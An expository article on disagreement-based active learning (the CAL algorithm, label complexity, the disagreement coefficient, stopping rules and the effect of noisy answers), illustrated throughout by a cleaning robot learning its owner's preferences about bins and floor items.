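# Disagreement-Based Active Learning: How Many Labels It Needs, and What That Implies for Settling Ambiguous Rewards

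## The problem: learning from few labels

In active learning, a machine learning program chooses which examples a person labels. The aim is to need far fewer labels than if the examples were chosen at random. Disagreement-based active learning is one of the best understood versions. The program selects an example only if the rules that still fit the evidence give different answers for it.

Suppose a cleaning robot has learned its reward in homes where everything on the floor was rubbish. That evidence fits a reward for removing rubbish and a reward for clearing everything off the floor equally well. The two rewards differ when a child leaves a drawing on the carpet, because only the second calls for removing it. The owner will answer a few questions about such new cases, but not thousands, so it matters a good deal which ones the robot asks.

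### The setting

Each situation gets one of two labels, 0 or 1. (Turning a question about rewards into one with two answers takes extra work.) The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of rules it considers. Each rule gives every situation a label. The robot's class might contain two rules, but the theory also allows infinitely many.

Situations arrive at random from a distribution P that the learner does not know. The error of a rule h is the probability that h mislabels a new situation from P, or err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]. Because this is an average over P, a rule with error 0.001 can be wrong about every situation of some particular kind, if that kind makes up at most a thousandth of P.

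The best rule in the class has error β. The learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most β + ε. The accuracy ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. The confidence parameter δ allows for some chance of failure, because any random sample may be badly unrepresentative. Computer scientists call this standard "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A method's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to meet this standard.

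The difficulty of the task depends first on what the user assumes about the labels. In the realizable case, some rule in the class gives the correct label everywhere and the labels contain no noise, so β = 0. In the agnostic case, the user makes no assumptions, so the person labeling may answer inconsistently, the class may lack a correct rule, or both.

It also depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of situations that the class can label in every possible way. For example, situations might differ only in a single number, such as how full a bin is, and the class might consist of rules of the form "empty it if the level is at least w". A single bin can get either label, depending on w. But the class can't label two bins in every possible way, because no threshold empties the less full bin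 without also emptying the fuller one, so d = 1 for thresholds.

### What random examples cost

In supervised learning, which this literature calls passive learning, a person labels every situation in a random sample. Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, derive how many labels are enough for a finite class in the realizable case. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the class holds N rules, the chance that at least one such rule agrees with all n labels is at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = (1/ε)·ln(N/δ). With a thousand rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 990 labels.

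The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rules, N, but halving ε doubles it. For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces ln N, and passive learning needs d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner needs more labels when no rule is perfect. One wrong answer no longer eliminates a rule, since even the best rule makes mistakes. The learner has to compare error rates instead, and telling a 10% error rate from an 11% one takes a large sample, much as it takes many tosses to spot a slightly biased coin. The number of labels a passive learner needs becomes βd/ε² + d/ε.

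That formula is now settled at every level of β. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a learner whose excess error after n labels is at most a constant times (√(βd/n) + d/n), leaving out the terms in δ. This matches a known lower bound. Setting each term to about ε and solving for n gives the two parts of the formula. The constant in the theorem is 200 million, so the formula describes how the number of labels grows, not how many a particular problem needs. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,000 labels when β = 0 and about 11,000 when β = 0.1.

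A person may never contradict themselves even though no rule in the class captures their judgement. Many people with firm views about drawings on carpets seem to be like this. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for passive learning and finds that the number of labels needed depends on the class. If there is no limit to the number of situations on which two rules can differ, an earlier result cited in the paper shows that the worst case still takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. If two rules can differ on at most K situations, the number grows only with 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that grows roughly as the cube root of K. Thresholds on a line have no such limit. Consistent answers therefore can't be relied on to make up for the lack of a good rule in the class.

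### Where the surviving rules disagree

A passive learner spends most of its labels on situations whose answer it could have worked out. To see which ones, keep track of two sets. The version space V is the set of rules that agree with every label so far. The disagreement region of V is the set of situations on which at least two rules in V give different labels:

DIS(V) = {x : some h and h′ in V have h(x) ≠ h′(x)}.

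In the realizable case, the correct rule never leaves the version space. All surviving rules agree outside the disagreement region, so their shared label there must be correct, and the learner can infer it without requesting it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) drew two consequences in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. Any mistake that a surviving rule makes must lie inside the region, so the region's probability is an upper limit on every surviving rule's error. That probability is also the chance that one more random example will give the learner new information. As a passive learner improves, this chance falls towards zero, and more and more of its labels add no information. An active learner can avoid this waste by drawing examples only from inside the region.

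### Finding a threshold with ten questions

The bins show how much there is to gain. Let ε = 0.001, and suppose that the owner's answers follow some threshold w exactly.

A passive learner's error is the probability that a bin's level falls between the learner's threshold and the true threshold, w. To reduce this error to 0.001, the learner needs a labelled bin in a stretch near w that has probability 0.001. About one random bin in a thousand lands there, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

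Now suppose we draw the same 1,000 bins without labels and sort them by level. Their hidden labels are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so the only unknown is where the change occurs, and there are 1,001 possibilities. Asking for the middle bin's label rules out about half of them, whatever the answer. Each further question, asked at the middle of the remaining range, again rules out about half. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten questions are always enough.

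Requiring high confidence adds very few questions. The chance that n random bins all miss a stretch of probability 0.001 is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,000. For 95% confidence, a learner therefore starts with a pool of 3,000 bins, and the search takes 12 questions, while passive learning takes 3,000 labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a larger example, in which the passive learner needs a million labels and the active one about 20. The literature calls it exponential savings when the number of labels grows with log(1/ε) instead of the 1/ε that passive learning needs.

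The version space is the set of thresholds between the highest bin labelled 0 and the lowest bin labelled 1, and the disagreement region is the gap between those bins. Binary search queries the middle of the gap. CAL, the basic disagreement-based procedure (named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), queries any situation in the gap that comes along.

### Why unlabelled situations get their own count

The ten questions also required 1,000 unlabelled bins, and active learning compares well with passive learning only because those bins are so easy to get. The idea relied on this from the start. Cohn and his co-authors split drawing a labelled example into two steps, first drawing the situation and then obtaining its label. Their example was speech, where recordings are plentiful but labelling the segments is laborious.

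Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives a similar example with webpages. A crawler quickly collects millions of them, but a person has to read each one to decide whether it is news. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrates the work involved in labelling with ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million pictures that took 48,940 paid annotators more than two years to label.

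Saving labels sometimes requires an enormous pool of unlabeled situations. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), Dasgupta constructed a problem in which the most useful situations make up only a tiny fraction τ of the distribution. A learner with a pool of order 1/τ finds some of them and needs only about log(1/ε) labels, while a learner with a smaller pool needs about 1/ε.

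*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) shows that this is not an isolated case. It studies halfspaces, rules that split a space in two with a flat surface, here one through the origin. Under mild conditions on the distribution, a learner with an unlimited pool needs a number of labels that grows only with log(1/ε). But for any pool size fixed in advance, in three or more dimensions, some distribution that meets the same conditions forces the label count back to order 1/ε.

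Alternatively, the learner can construct the situation it asks about (a synthesised query) instead of relying on the pool to contain one. For halfspaces, this takes close to the fewest possible labels under every distribution. It assumes that a person can give a sensible answer about an invented situation.

### Where the theory came from

The idea goes back at least to *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (Atlas, Cohn and Ladner, 1989). Later work built on the form it took in their 1994 paper, which assumed labels without noise. That paper used neural networks to approximate the disagreement region, because computing the region exactly is hard even for simple classes.

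In 2006, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford extended the theory to noisy labels with an algorithm named A², for "agnostic active". *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) describes it as the first general-purpose agnostic method with a proven improvement over passive learning. In 2007, Hanneke bounded the number of labels A² needs, using the disagreement coefficient, which relates the size of the disagreement region to how close the surviving rules are to the best one. The same year, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni gave a simpler agnostic algorithm that relies on an ordinary supervised learner. Hanneke's 2014 survey put the scattered results into a single framework and remains the natural place to look up a proof.

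Views on how much active learning helps with noisy labels have since shifted back and forth. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarizes one line of work as showing that, without assumptions about the labels, active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025), Hanneke proved that the leading term of the best possible label count is always smaller than the passive one, by a factor proportional to β. The two results are broadly compatible, because this saving is large when the best rule is nearly perfect but modest when it errs often.

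### Questions to settle before relying on it

A learner can fail permanently if it follows the obvious strategy of fitting one rule and querying the situations that rule is least sure about. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives a small example with data in four clumps and no threshold that classifies all of it correctly. The learner happens to start with labels from the two big outer clumps, puts its boundary in one of the small middle ones, and from then on queries only that clump. It never queries the other small clump because it is already sure, wrongly, of the label there. Its error stays at 5% however many more labels it gets, while the best threshold has 2.5%. Keeping the whole version space guards against this, since it still contains rules that treat the neglected clump differently.

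Learning a threshold with ten questions is the easiest case in active learning. Hanneke's survey contrasts it with learning rules that label a point 1 if it lies inside some unknown rectangle. As long as every answer is 0, a tiny rectangle around any unlabelled point still fits the answers, so nearly the whole space stays in dispute and each answer settles only a single point. According to Zhu, exponential savings in labels usually appear only for fairly simple classes and under favourable noise. Results in practice have been just as mixed, and some active methods have done worse than random sampling.

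Knowing when to stop is easier, at least in the realizable case. The learner can estimate the probability of the disagreement region without labels, by drawing situations and counting how many the surviving rules still disagree on. Once that probability is below ε, every surviving rule has error below ε. This argument fails if no rule in the class is perfect, because the surviving rules can all agree on a wrong label.

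Lastly, the distribution behind the pool may not include the situations that matter. Suppose the robot draws its pool from the homes it trained in, where everything on the floor was rubbish, so its two candidate rewards agree on every situation there. The disagreement region then has probability zero, and the robot stops before asking any questions. Its guarantee of zero error in those homes is valid, but it still can't determine what to do about the drawing.

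## Running the noise-free procedure

CAL goes through the pool one situation at a time and requests a label only when it can't work the label out. It keeps the version space V, which starts as the whole hypothesis class, and a record of every situation so far with its label. Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, gives the steps roughly as follows:

1. Take the next situation x from the pool.
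2. Check whether any two rules in V give x different labels.
3. If they do, ask the person for the label. If they don't, infer it, by using the label that all the rules in V give x.
4. Add x and its label to the record, and remove from V every rule that gives x a different label.
5. Go back to step 1, or stop and return any rule that is still in V.

Only requested labels narrow the version space V. An inferred label never changes V, because every rule in V already agrees with it. The inferred labels are still worth recording, because they matter for deciding when to stop.

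As each situation arrives, CAL decides whether to request its label, so it doesn't need the whole pool in advance. Jamieson and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that sorts most messages itself and shows the user only the ones it can't classify.

### Why the inferred labels are correct

In the realizable case, the correct rule, h*, never leaves the version space, and the inferred labels are correct. The previous section relied on both facts, which Hsu proves by following the procedure through the pool.

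At the start, V is the whole class, so it contains h*. Now suppose that V still contains h* when some situation x arrives.

- If CAL infers the label, every rule in V agrees on it. One of those rules is h*, which is always right, so the inferred label is correct.
- If CAL asks, the person gives the correct label, which is also the label that h* gives.

In both cases the recorded label is correct and h* agrees with it, so step 4 leaves h* in V. The same argument then applies to each remaining situation in the pool.

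This proof uses realizability twice. First, the class has to contain h* at the start. Second, every answer has to agree with h*, or step 4 will remove h* from the class.

Tosh points out in *Active learning* that, in the realizable case, CAL never needs more labels than a passive learner that returns any rule fitting its data. CAL draws its situations at random and keeps all of them, so its record is an ordinary random sample with correct labels, like the one a passive learner gets by requesting every label. After n situations, CAL's rule therefore has the same guarantee as a passive learner's rule after n labels, and CAL has requested at most n.

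### A run on ten bins

Suppose the owner wants the robot to empty any bin that is at least 60% full. The robot knows only that it should empty bins at or above some threshold w, which is above 0% and at most 100%. Ten bins arrive in random order.

As before, the disagreement region is the gap between the highest bin labelled 0 ("leave it") and the lowest bin labelled 1 ("empty it").

| Bin | Level | Decision | Label | Thresholds left in V | Labels spent |
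|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | ask | 0 | 35 < w ≤ 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 82% | ask | 1 | 35 < w ≤ 82 | 2 |
| 3 | 20% | infer | 0 | 35 < w ≤ 82 | 2 |
| 4 | 64% | ask | 1 | 35 < w ≤ 64 | 3 |
| 5 | 90% | infer | 1 | 35 < w ≤ 64 | 3 |
| 6 | 58% | ask | 0 | 58 < w ≤ 64 | 4 |
| 7 | 71% | infer | 1 | 58 < w ≤ 64 | 4 |
| 8 | 50% | infer | 0 | 58 < w ≤ 64 | 4 |
| 9 | 43% | infer | 0 | 58 < w ≤ 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 61% | ask | 1 | 58 < w ≤ 61 | 5 |

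The robot asks about five bins and infers the labels of the other five. It asks less often as the range narrows, querying three of the first four bins and two of the last six.

Binary search takes fewer questions on these bins, but it needs all ten in advance, sorted by level. It might start with the fifth lowest, at 58%, and get a 0. The next question is about the middle of the five bins above that, at 71%, which gets a 1. That leaves the bins at 61% and 64%. The lower one gets a 1, so the higher one must be a 1 too. Binary search takes three questions here, and never more than four for ten bins.

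The number of questions CAL asks depends on the order in which the bins arrive, because it asks about a bin only if no earlier bin lies between that bin and the threshold. If the bins at 58% and 61% come first, CAL asks about those two and infers the labels of the other eight. If the bins arrive from the two ends inwards, it asks about all ten.

Of the five bins below the threshold, the k-th to arrive is the fullest so far with probability 1/k. Over all orders, CAL therefore asks about an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.3 of them. The average above the threshold is the same, so the total is about 4.6. For 1,000 bins, half on each side of the threshold, the same calculation gives about 13.6 questions, compared with ten for binary search.

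So choosing at random inside the region takes roughly a third more questions than binary search in this case. Dasgupta calls CAL "mellow" because it queries any situation whose label it can't infer, however little the answer may rule out. In some other classes, more selective rules can save much more than a third. But CAL is more general because it needs only a way to test for disagreement, whereas binary search relies on the bins being ordered along a line.

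### Testing for disagreement without listing the rules

For thresholds, two numbers describe the whole version space. Most classes have no such shortcut, and a list of the surviving rules would be enormous or infinite. CAL can avoid the list by using an ordinary training program, one that looks for a rule that fits a set of labelled examples. To test a situation x, run the program twice:

- once on the record plus x with the label 0;
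- once on the record plus x with the label 1.

If both runs find a rule, ask for the label. If only one does, infer the label used in that run.

This gives the same decisions as the original test. If both runs succeed, they find two rules that fit the record, and so are in V, but give x different labels. Conversely, if two rules in V disagree about x, each solves one of the runs, so both runs can succeed. If a run fails, no rule in V gives x the label tried in that run. At least one run always succeeds, since V contains at least one rule and that rule gives x some label.

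Bin 4 in the table is 64% full. When the robot reaches it, the record holds a 0 at 35%, a 1 at 82% and a 0 at 20%. The label 0 fits this record if w = 70, and the label 1 fits if w = 50, so the robot asks. Bin 5 is 90% full. The label 0 would need a threshold above 90, which the 1 at 82% rules out, so the robot infers the label 1.

In practice, one new run per situation is enough. The robot already has a rule that fits the record and gives x a label, so it only has to try the opposite label.

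Hsu notes that for halfspaces, each run amounts to solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers handle well. But the method relies on the training program finding a rule whenever one exists. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this, because it can get stuck and fail even when a rule exists. CAL would then infer a label that it should have requested, and might infer it wrongly.

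In 1989, Atlas and colleagues used a workaround for neural networks. They trained two networks on the same labelled examples, plus many random background points. They trained one network to assign 0 to as many background points as possible, and the other to assign 1 to as many as possible. The program then requested labels where the networks disagreed. Two networks can't represent every rule that fits the labelled examples, so this method finds only part of the disagreement region.

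It still helped when they tested it on predicting whether a power system was at risk of overload. Training on 3,000 random examples gave an error of 0.86%, while 1,500 random examples followed by 1,500 selected ones gave 0.56%. Cohn and colleagues point out that it is safer for the approximate region to be too large. If it contains the whole true region, the learner wastes some labels but doesn't overlook anything.

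### Asking in batches

Retraining after every answer is slow and keeps the person waiting between questions. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (Hira, Kau and Sorrell, 2024) describes a batch version for finite classes that works in rounds. In each round, the learner draws k situations at random from the current disagreement region, which it can do by drawing from the pool and discarding those outside it. It requests labels for all k, then removes every rule that gets any of them wrong.

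If k is large enough, each round very likely cuts the region's probability by at least half, so ten rounds bring it below 0.001. The required k depends on the disagreement coefficient. As before, h* survives because it agrees with every answer.

Batches lead to some redundant questions, because the learner doesn't update the region until the round is over. Suppose the robot takes the ten bins in two batches of five. In the first round it asks about all five, although the answer at 35% settles the bin at 20%, and the answer at 82% settles the one at 90%. After that round the possible thresholds are 35 < w ≤ 64, so in the second round the robot asks only about the bins at 58%, 50%, 43% and 61%. It uses nine labels in total, while the one-at-a-time version used five.

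Smaller batches waste fewer labels. Atlas and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether most of 25 binary digits were 1s. The error tended to fall as they split the sampling into more rounds, up to 20. But when Cohn and colleagues had a program learn rectangles, they found that the improvement shrank as the batch size approached one. Fairly small batches should therefore give most of the benefit while avoiding much of the retraining.

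### When to stop

CAL can stop once the disagreement region has probability at most ε. No rule left in V has error above that probability, so CAL can return any of them.

Suppose bin levels are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In the run above, the region's probability starts at 1 and drops to 0.65, 0.47, 0.29, 0.06 and finally 0.03 over the five answers. The robot could stop after the fifth answer if ε were 0.05, but not if it were 0.01. The bound is slightly loose, because the worst surviving threshold, just above 58, has an error of about 0.02.

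The learner estimates the region's probability without labels by running the disagreement test on newly drawn situations. They have to be new because reusing the ten bins in the table would give an estimate of 0. None of those bins is in dispute at the end, but the region still has probability 0.03.

In general, a learner can stop after ln(1/δ)/ε undisputed situations in a row. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,000, the same as the pool size in the earlier threshold example. A learner that repeats the check has more chances to stop too early, so it should allow a smaller chance of error each time. Allowing δ/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th check keeps the total chance of error below δ.

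Sometimes the probability of the region of disagreement never falls. In Hanneke's rectangle example, if the correct rectangle has probability zero, a learner that runs until the region's probability falls will request labels forever.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem with a stopping rule based on how many unlabelled situations the learner has drawn. This works in the realizable case because CAL's record is a random sample with correct labels, so the passive bound applies to it. In the earlier example with a thousand rules, CAL can stop after about 990 situations, whether it has asked about all of them or only 20. The number of questions it asks depends mostly on how fast the region's probability falls, as Hanneke explains in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015).

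CAL may return any surviving rule, so two runs with the same owner can end with different rules. Hira and colleagues modify CAL so that two runs on separate samples, using the same internal random choices, return the same rule with high probability. The modified procedure needs more labels, but the number still grows only logarithmically with 1/ε.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose that in the ten-bin example the owner answers the second question incorrectly and says to leave the bin that is 82% full. The robot removes every threshold up to 82, including the correct one. It then wrongly infers that it should leave the bins at 64%, 71% and 61%. It asks only one more question, about the bin at 90%, and ends with 82 < w ≤ 90. This run takes three labels instead of five, so it would look more efficient to an observer who didn't know about the mistake.

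Seeing more bins doesn't fix this. From now on the robot asks only about bins between 82% and 90%, and correct answers there only lower the upper limit towards 82%. The region's probability falls towards zero and the robot stops, apparently guaranteed an error of at most ε. Its error is actually at least 22%, because every remaining rule leaves all the bins between 60% and 82%.

Any wrong answer removes h*, and CAL never puts a rule back. How much error this adds depends on the question. A mistake on the last bin in the table, at 61%, would add only about one percentage point. CAL's later questions tend to be close calls like that one, where mistakes are more likely but each adds less error. Even rare mistakes can be a problem, because if each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a run of 14 questions has a 13% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

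The one-at-a-time procedure never reveals the mistake. CAL asks a question only when V contains rules for both answers, so at least one rule survives whatever the owner says. Hsu writes that the assumption that a perfect rule exists can become "a self-fulfilling delusion", because CAL always ends up with a rule that fits its record perfectly, even if no rule in the class fits the true labels.

A passive learner would detect the same slip, because its ten labels in order of level would be five 0s followed by 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, and no threshold fits them all. The thresholds with the fewest mistakes would still be the ones between 58 and 61. The batch version can also detect the slip. In the first batch of five, the owner would say to leave the bin at 82% and empty the one at 64%. No threshold allows both, so the version space V would be empty, which is one of the conditions Beygelzimer and colleagues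 use to end a run.

The same thing can happen even if the owner makes no mistake. Suppose the owner wants bins with food scraps emptied at 30% and other bins at 60%, but the robot's class has a single threshold for all bins. If the first bin is at 35% and contains food, the owner truthfully says to empty it. The robot removes every threshold above 35% and then empties half-full bins of paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues analyse CAL when the answers are correct but the class may lack a correct rule. They can still bound how often a surviving rule is wrong inside the disagreement region, but CAL alone gives no bound on mistakes outside it, where the surviving rules all agree.

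One precaution is to ask about a few random situations that the robot considers settled. If the error is 22%, ten such questions would expose a mistake about 92% of the time. But using such questions to confirm that the error is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 labels, as many as passive learning needs.

A more thorough remedy is to require more than one answer before removing a rule. As Hira and colleagues describe it, the noise-tolerant algorithm A² removes a rule only once its error rate over many labels is clearly too high.

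## Predicting the number of labels with the disagreement coefficient

The number of labels CAL requests depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks, and we can predict this number using the disagreement coefficient θ. The analysis again covers the realizable case, where h* is the correct rule.

The rules that remain after many labels tend to have small errors, but the region where they disagree can still be large. Suppose 100 rules remain besides h*, each wrong on 1% of situations. If they are all wrong on the same 1%, the region has probability 0.01 and CAL rarely requests a label. If each is wrong on a different 1%, the region covers every situation, and CAL still requests a label for each one that arrives. The disagreement coefficient measures how widely the errors of nearly correct rules are scattered.

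### Defining the coefficient

The distance between two rules is the probability that they label a random situation differently, P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]. The ball B(h, r) is the set of rules in the class within distance r of h. Because h* is always right, a rule's distance from h* is its error. So B(h*, r) contains exactly the rules with error at most r, and its disagreement region contains every situation that at least one of those rules gets wrong.

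The coefficient compares the probability of this region with r, and takes the largest ratio over all r above ε:

θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r.

For the 100 rules, the ratio at r = 0.01 is 1 if they all make the same mistakes and 100 if no two share a mistake. A probability can't exceed 1, so θ(ε) is never more than 1/ε.

For thresholds, θ is 2. Suppose again that bin levels are spread evenly and the true threshold is 60%. The rules with error at most r = 0.01 are the thresholds between 59% and 61%. Some of them are wrong about bins just below 60% and others about bins just above, so the region has probability 0.02, twice r. The ratio stays at 2 until r reaches 0.4, where the region extends to the top of the scale, and it falls for larger r.

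An argument in Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* shows that θ is at most 2 for any distribution of levels. Starting from the true threshold, we move down as long as the bins we pass have total probability at most r, then return to the true threshold and do the same moving up. Every threshold in the ball of radius r lies between the two stopping points, so the disagreement region has probability at most 2r. At the end of the run on ten bins, the region's probability was about 1.5 times the largest error among the surviving thresholds.

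### From the coefficient to a number of labels

Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, derives CAL's label count by showing that a fixed number of labels is enough to halve the region's probability. One round of the argument goes like this:

1. Let Δ be the probability of the region at the start of the round. The surviving rules all agree with h* outside the region, so they make mistakes only inside it.
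2. Let CAL request λ more labels. By then, at least λ new situations have landed in the region as it stood at the start of the round. They are a random sample from it, and CAL knows all their labels, because it has either requested or inferred each one.
3. Apply the passive learning bound inside the region. If λ is about θ(d log θ + log(1/δ)), every rule that still fits is wrong about at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region.
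4. The region has probability Δ, so each surviving rule has error at most Δ/(2θ). The survivors therefore all lie in the ball B(h*, Δ/(2θ)).
5. By the definition of θ, the disagreement region of that ball has probability at most θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2.

The region's probability is at most 1 to begin with, so log₂(1/ε) rounds bring it down to ε. Every surviving rule then has error at most ε.

Each round is a small passive learning problem with target accuracy 1/(2θ). Halving the survivors' errors would not be enough, because scattered errors can make the region up to θ times as large as any single rule's error. CAL saves labels because the target accuracy within a round doesn't depend on ε. The coefficient θ(ε) ignores radii below ε because CAL can stop once every survivor has error at most ε.

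Multiplying the labels per round by the number of rounds gives a total of at most a constant times

θ(ε) · (d ln(eθ(ε)) + ln(log₂(1/ε)/δ)) · log₂(1/ε).

The inner log₂(1/ε) appears because every round must succeed, so the rounds share the allowed failure probability δ. If θ stays bounded as ε shrinks, the label count grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε), while passive learning needs about d/ε labels. Jamieson (2010), in *Realizable Active Learning Notes*, reaches a similar bound by halving the largest error among the surviving hypotheses instead of the probability of the disagreement region.

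In Hanneke's proof, λ = 8θ(d ln(8eθ) + ln(2/δ′)), where δ′ is the allowed chance of failure in each round. For thresholds with ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the algorithm runs for ten rounds, so δ′ = 0.005. This gives 157 labels per round and 1,570 in total.

CAL needs far fewer labels than its bound suggests. By the averaging calculation in the previous section, it requests about 16 labels while working through 3,000 bins with the threshold in the middle. The passive bound used in step 3 is also loose. Applied to the whole distribution, it gives 31,000 labels for a task where 3,000 are enough. Both bounds are therefore poor estimates of how many labels are needed, but they are more useful for showing how the count grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.000001, CAL's bound rises to about 3,400 labels and the passive bound to 46 million.

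### Intervals and the cost of finding the target

Suppose the owner allows vacuuming during one unbroken period each day, and the robot has to learn when that period starts and ends. It draws random times of day and can ask whether vacuuming is allowed at each one. The class is the set of all intervals within the day. Let p be the fraction of the day that the true period covers.

In the first case, r is smaller than p. An interval that misses the true period is wrong about all of it, so its error is at least p and it isn't in the ball. Every interval in the ball therefore overlaps the true period, and each of its ends is within r of the correct one. The rules can disagree up to r before and r after each end of the true period, for a total of up to 4r.

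When r is larger than p, an interval of length r − p has error at most r wherever it lies, since at worst it misses the true period and wrongly allows its own length. Such intervals cover the whole day, so the region has probability 1 and the ratio is 1/r, which rises toward 1/p as r decreases toward p. Together, the two cases give θ = max(1/p, 4).

An eight-hour period gives θ = 4, a three-hour period gives 8, and a fifteen-minute period gives 96. The 1/p is the average number of questions CAL needs to find the period, because it has to ask about every time of day it draws until the owner first says yes, as with the rectangles in the first section. Afterwards, CAL only has to locate two thresholds, and the ratio is at most 4. The bound overestimates the number of labels here because it includes a factor of 1/p in every round, although CAL has to find the period only once.

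If the owner never allows vacuuming, p = 0. For every r, the ball then contains all intervals of length up to r, so the disagreement region is the whole day and θ(ε) = 1/ε. The bound is no better than the passive one, and CAL asks about everything. Over all targets and radii, θ for intervals is infinite, which is the value Jamieson lists.

### Linear separators on a sphere

A robot might instead describe each situation by d numbers and act if a weighted sum of them is positive. Such rules are halfspaces through the origin, also called linear separators, and their VC dimension is d. Suppose the situations are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1.

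If the boundaries of two such rules meet at an angle α, the rules disagree on two opposite wedges with total probability α/π. The ball of radius r therefore contains every rule whose boundary is tilted by at most πr from the true one. Each of these rules is wrong only in its own wedges, which narrow to nothing where its boundary crosses the true one. But a boundary can tilt in any direction, so the wedges together fill a band along the whole true boundary, extending about πr to each side.

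In high dimensions, most of a sphere lies close to any flat surface through its centre. A typical point is about 1/√d away, so a band extending πr to each side has probability proportional to r√d. This is why θ is of order √d. Hanneke shows that θ is between (π/4)√d and π√d for d above 2. For d = 100 these bounds are about 8 and 31, and calculating θ from the geometry gives about 25.

CAL's bound is then of order d^(3/2)·log(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors. Sharma quotes a lower bound of order d·log(1/ε) for any learner in this setting, so CAL's bound could be too large by a factor of √d.

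The table compares the three classes at 95% confidence, using the constants in Hanneke's proof. The passive figures come from the same loose passive bound to keep the comparison fair.

| Class | d | θ | CAL, ε = 0.001 | Passive, ε = 0.001 | CAL, ε = 0.000001 | Passive, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 1,600 | 31,000 | 3,400 | 46 million |
| Intervals, p = 1/8 | 2 | 8 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 22,000 | 84 million |
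| Linear separators | 100 | 25 | 1.3 million | 2.4 million | 2.5 million | 3.8 billion |

For the separators, CAL's bound is more than half the passive bound at ε = 0.001, but about 1,500 times smaller at ε = 0.000001. So a finite θ guarantees large savings once ε is small enough, but ε may have to be much smaller than 1/θ.

### Reusing a known value

Hanneke also gives three rules for carrying a known θ over to a related problem. If the probabilities two distributions give to any set of situations never differ by more than a factor of 2, their coefficients differ by at most a factor of 4. If situations come from a mixture of two distributions, as when a robot divides its time between two homes, θ is at most the sum of the two distributions' coefficients. If the learner merges two hypothesis classes, θ is at most the sum of their coefficients plus 2.

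### Decision trees

A decision tree labels a situation by testing one feature at a time, for example whether an object weighs at least 50 grams. Earlier work showed that θ is finite for trees on evenly spread continuous data, but gave no value. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bound on θ.

They assume that the data are n points filling a regular grid and that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice. If every path has at most t tests, θ is at most of order (ln n)^t. Their lower bound grows as (ln n)^(t−1) when t and the number of features are fixed, so the exponent does increase with the height of the tree.

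Both assumptions are needed, for much the same reason that short intervals are hard to learn. If a tree may test a feature twice, it can check that the weight is at least 50 grams and then at most 50 grams, which isolates a thin slice of the data. A tree that assigns the label 1 only to that slice disagrees with the tree that labels everything 0 on very little of the data. There is such a tree for every slice, and together the slices cover the data. With k features, this makes θ at least of order n^(1/k).

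Testing each feature only once doesn't help if the points lie along a diagonal, so that all the features rise together. A test on one feature can then cut off everything below a chosen point, and a test on another can cut off everything above it. A tree can therefore isolate any single point, so θ is of order n. The diagonal is an extreme case, but features in real data are often correlated.

Even when both assumptions hold, the result is informative only for shallow trees. With a million points and ignoring constants, (ln n)^t is about 2,600 for three tests per path, 500,000 for five and 7 million for six, but θ can never exceed the number of points. A modest departure from the grid matters less. By Hanneke's rule for similar distributions, giving some points up to twice the weight of others raises θ at most fourfold.

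### Heavy tails

The √d result for linear separators relied on situations being spread evenly in every direction. Sharma studies a family called s-concave distributions, which can have heavy tails, meaning that situations very far from the average are relatively common. At s = 0, the family consists of the log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian, and more negative values of s allow heavier tails. The analysis assumes that each distribution has mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and that d is at least 3.

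The largest θ in the family depends on s as follows:

- If s is above −1/(d+1), θ is at most of order log(1/ε).
- If s is above −1/d but no higher than −1/(d+1), θ can reach order ε^(−(d−2)/d).
- If s is −1/d or lower, θ can reach order 1/ε, the largest value possible.

In ten dimensions, the two cut-offs are about −0.091 and −0.1, so a small change in the tails changes θ a lot. With ε = 0.001 and constants ignored, θ rises from about 7 to 250 and then to 1,000.

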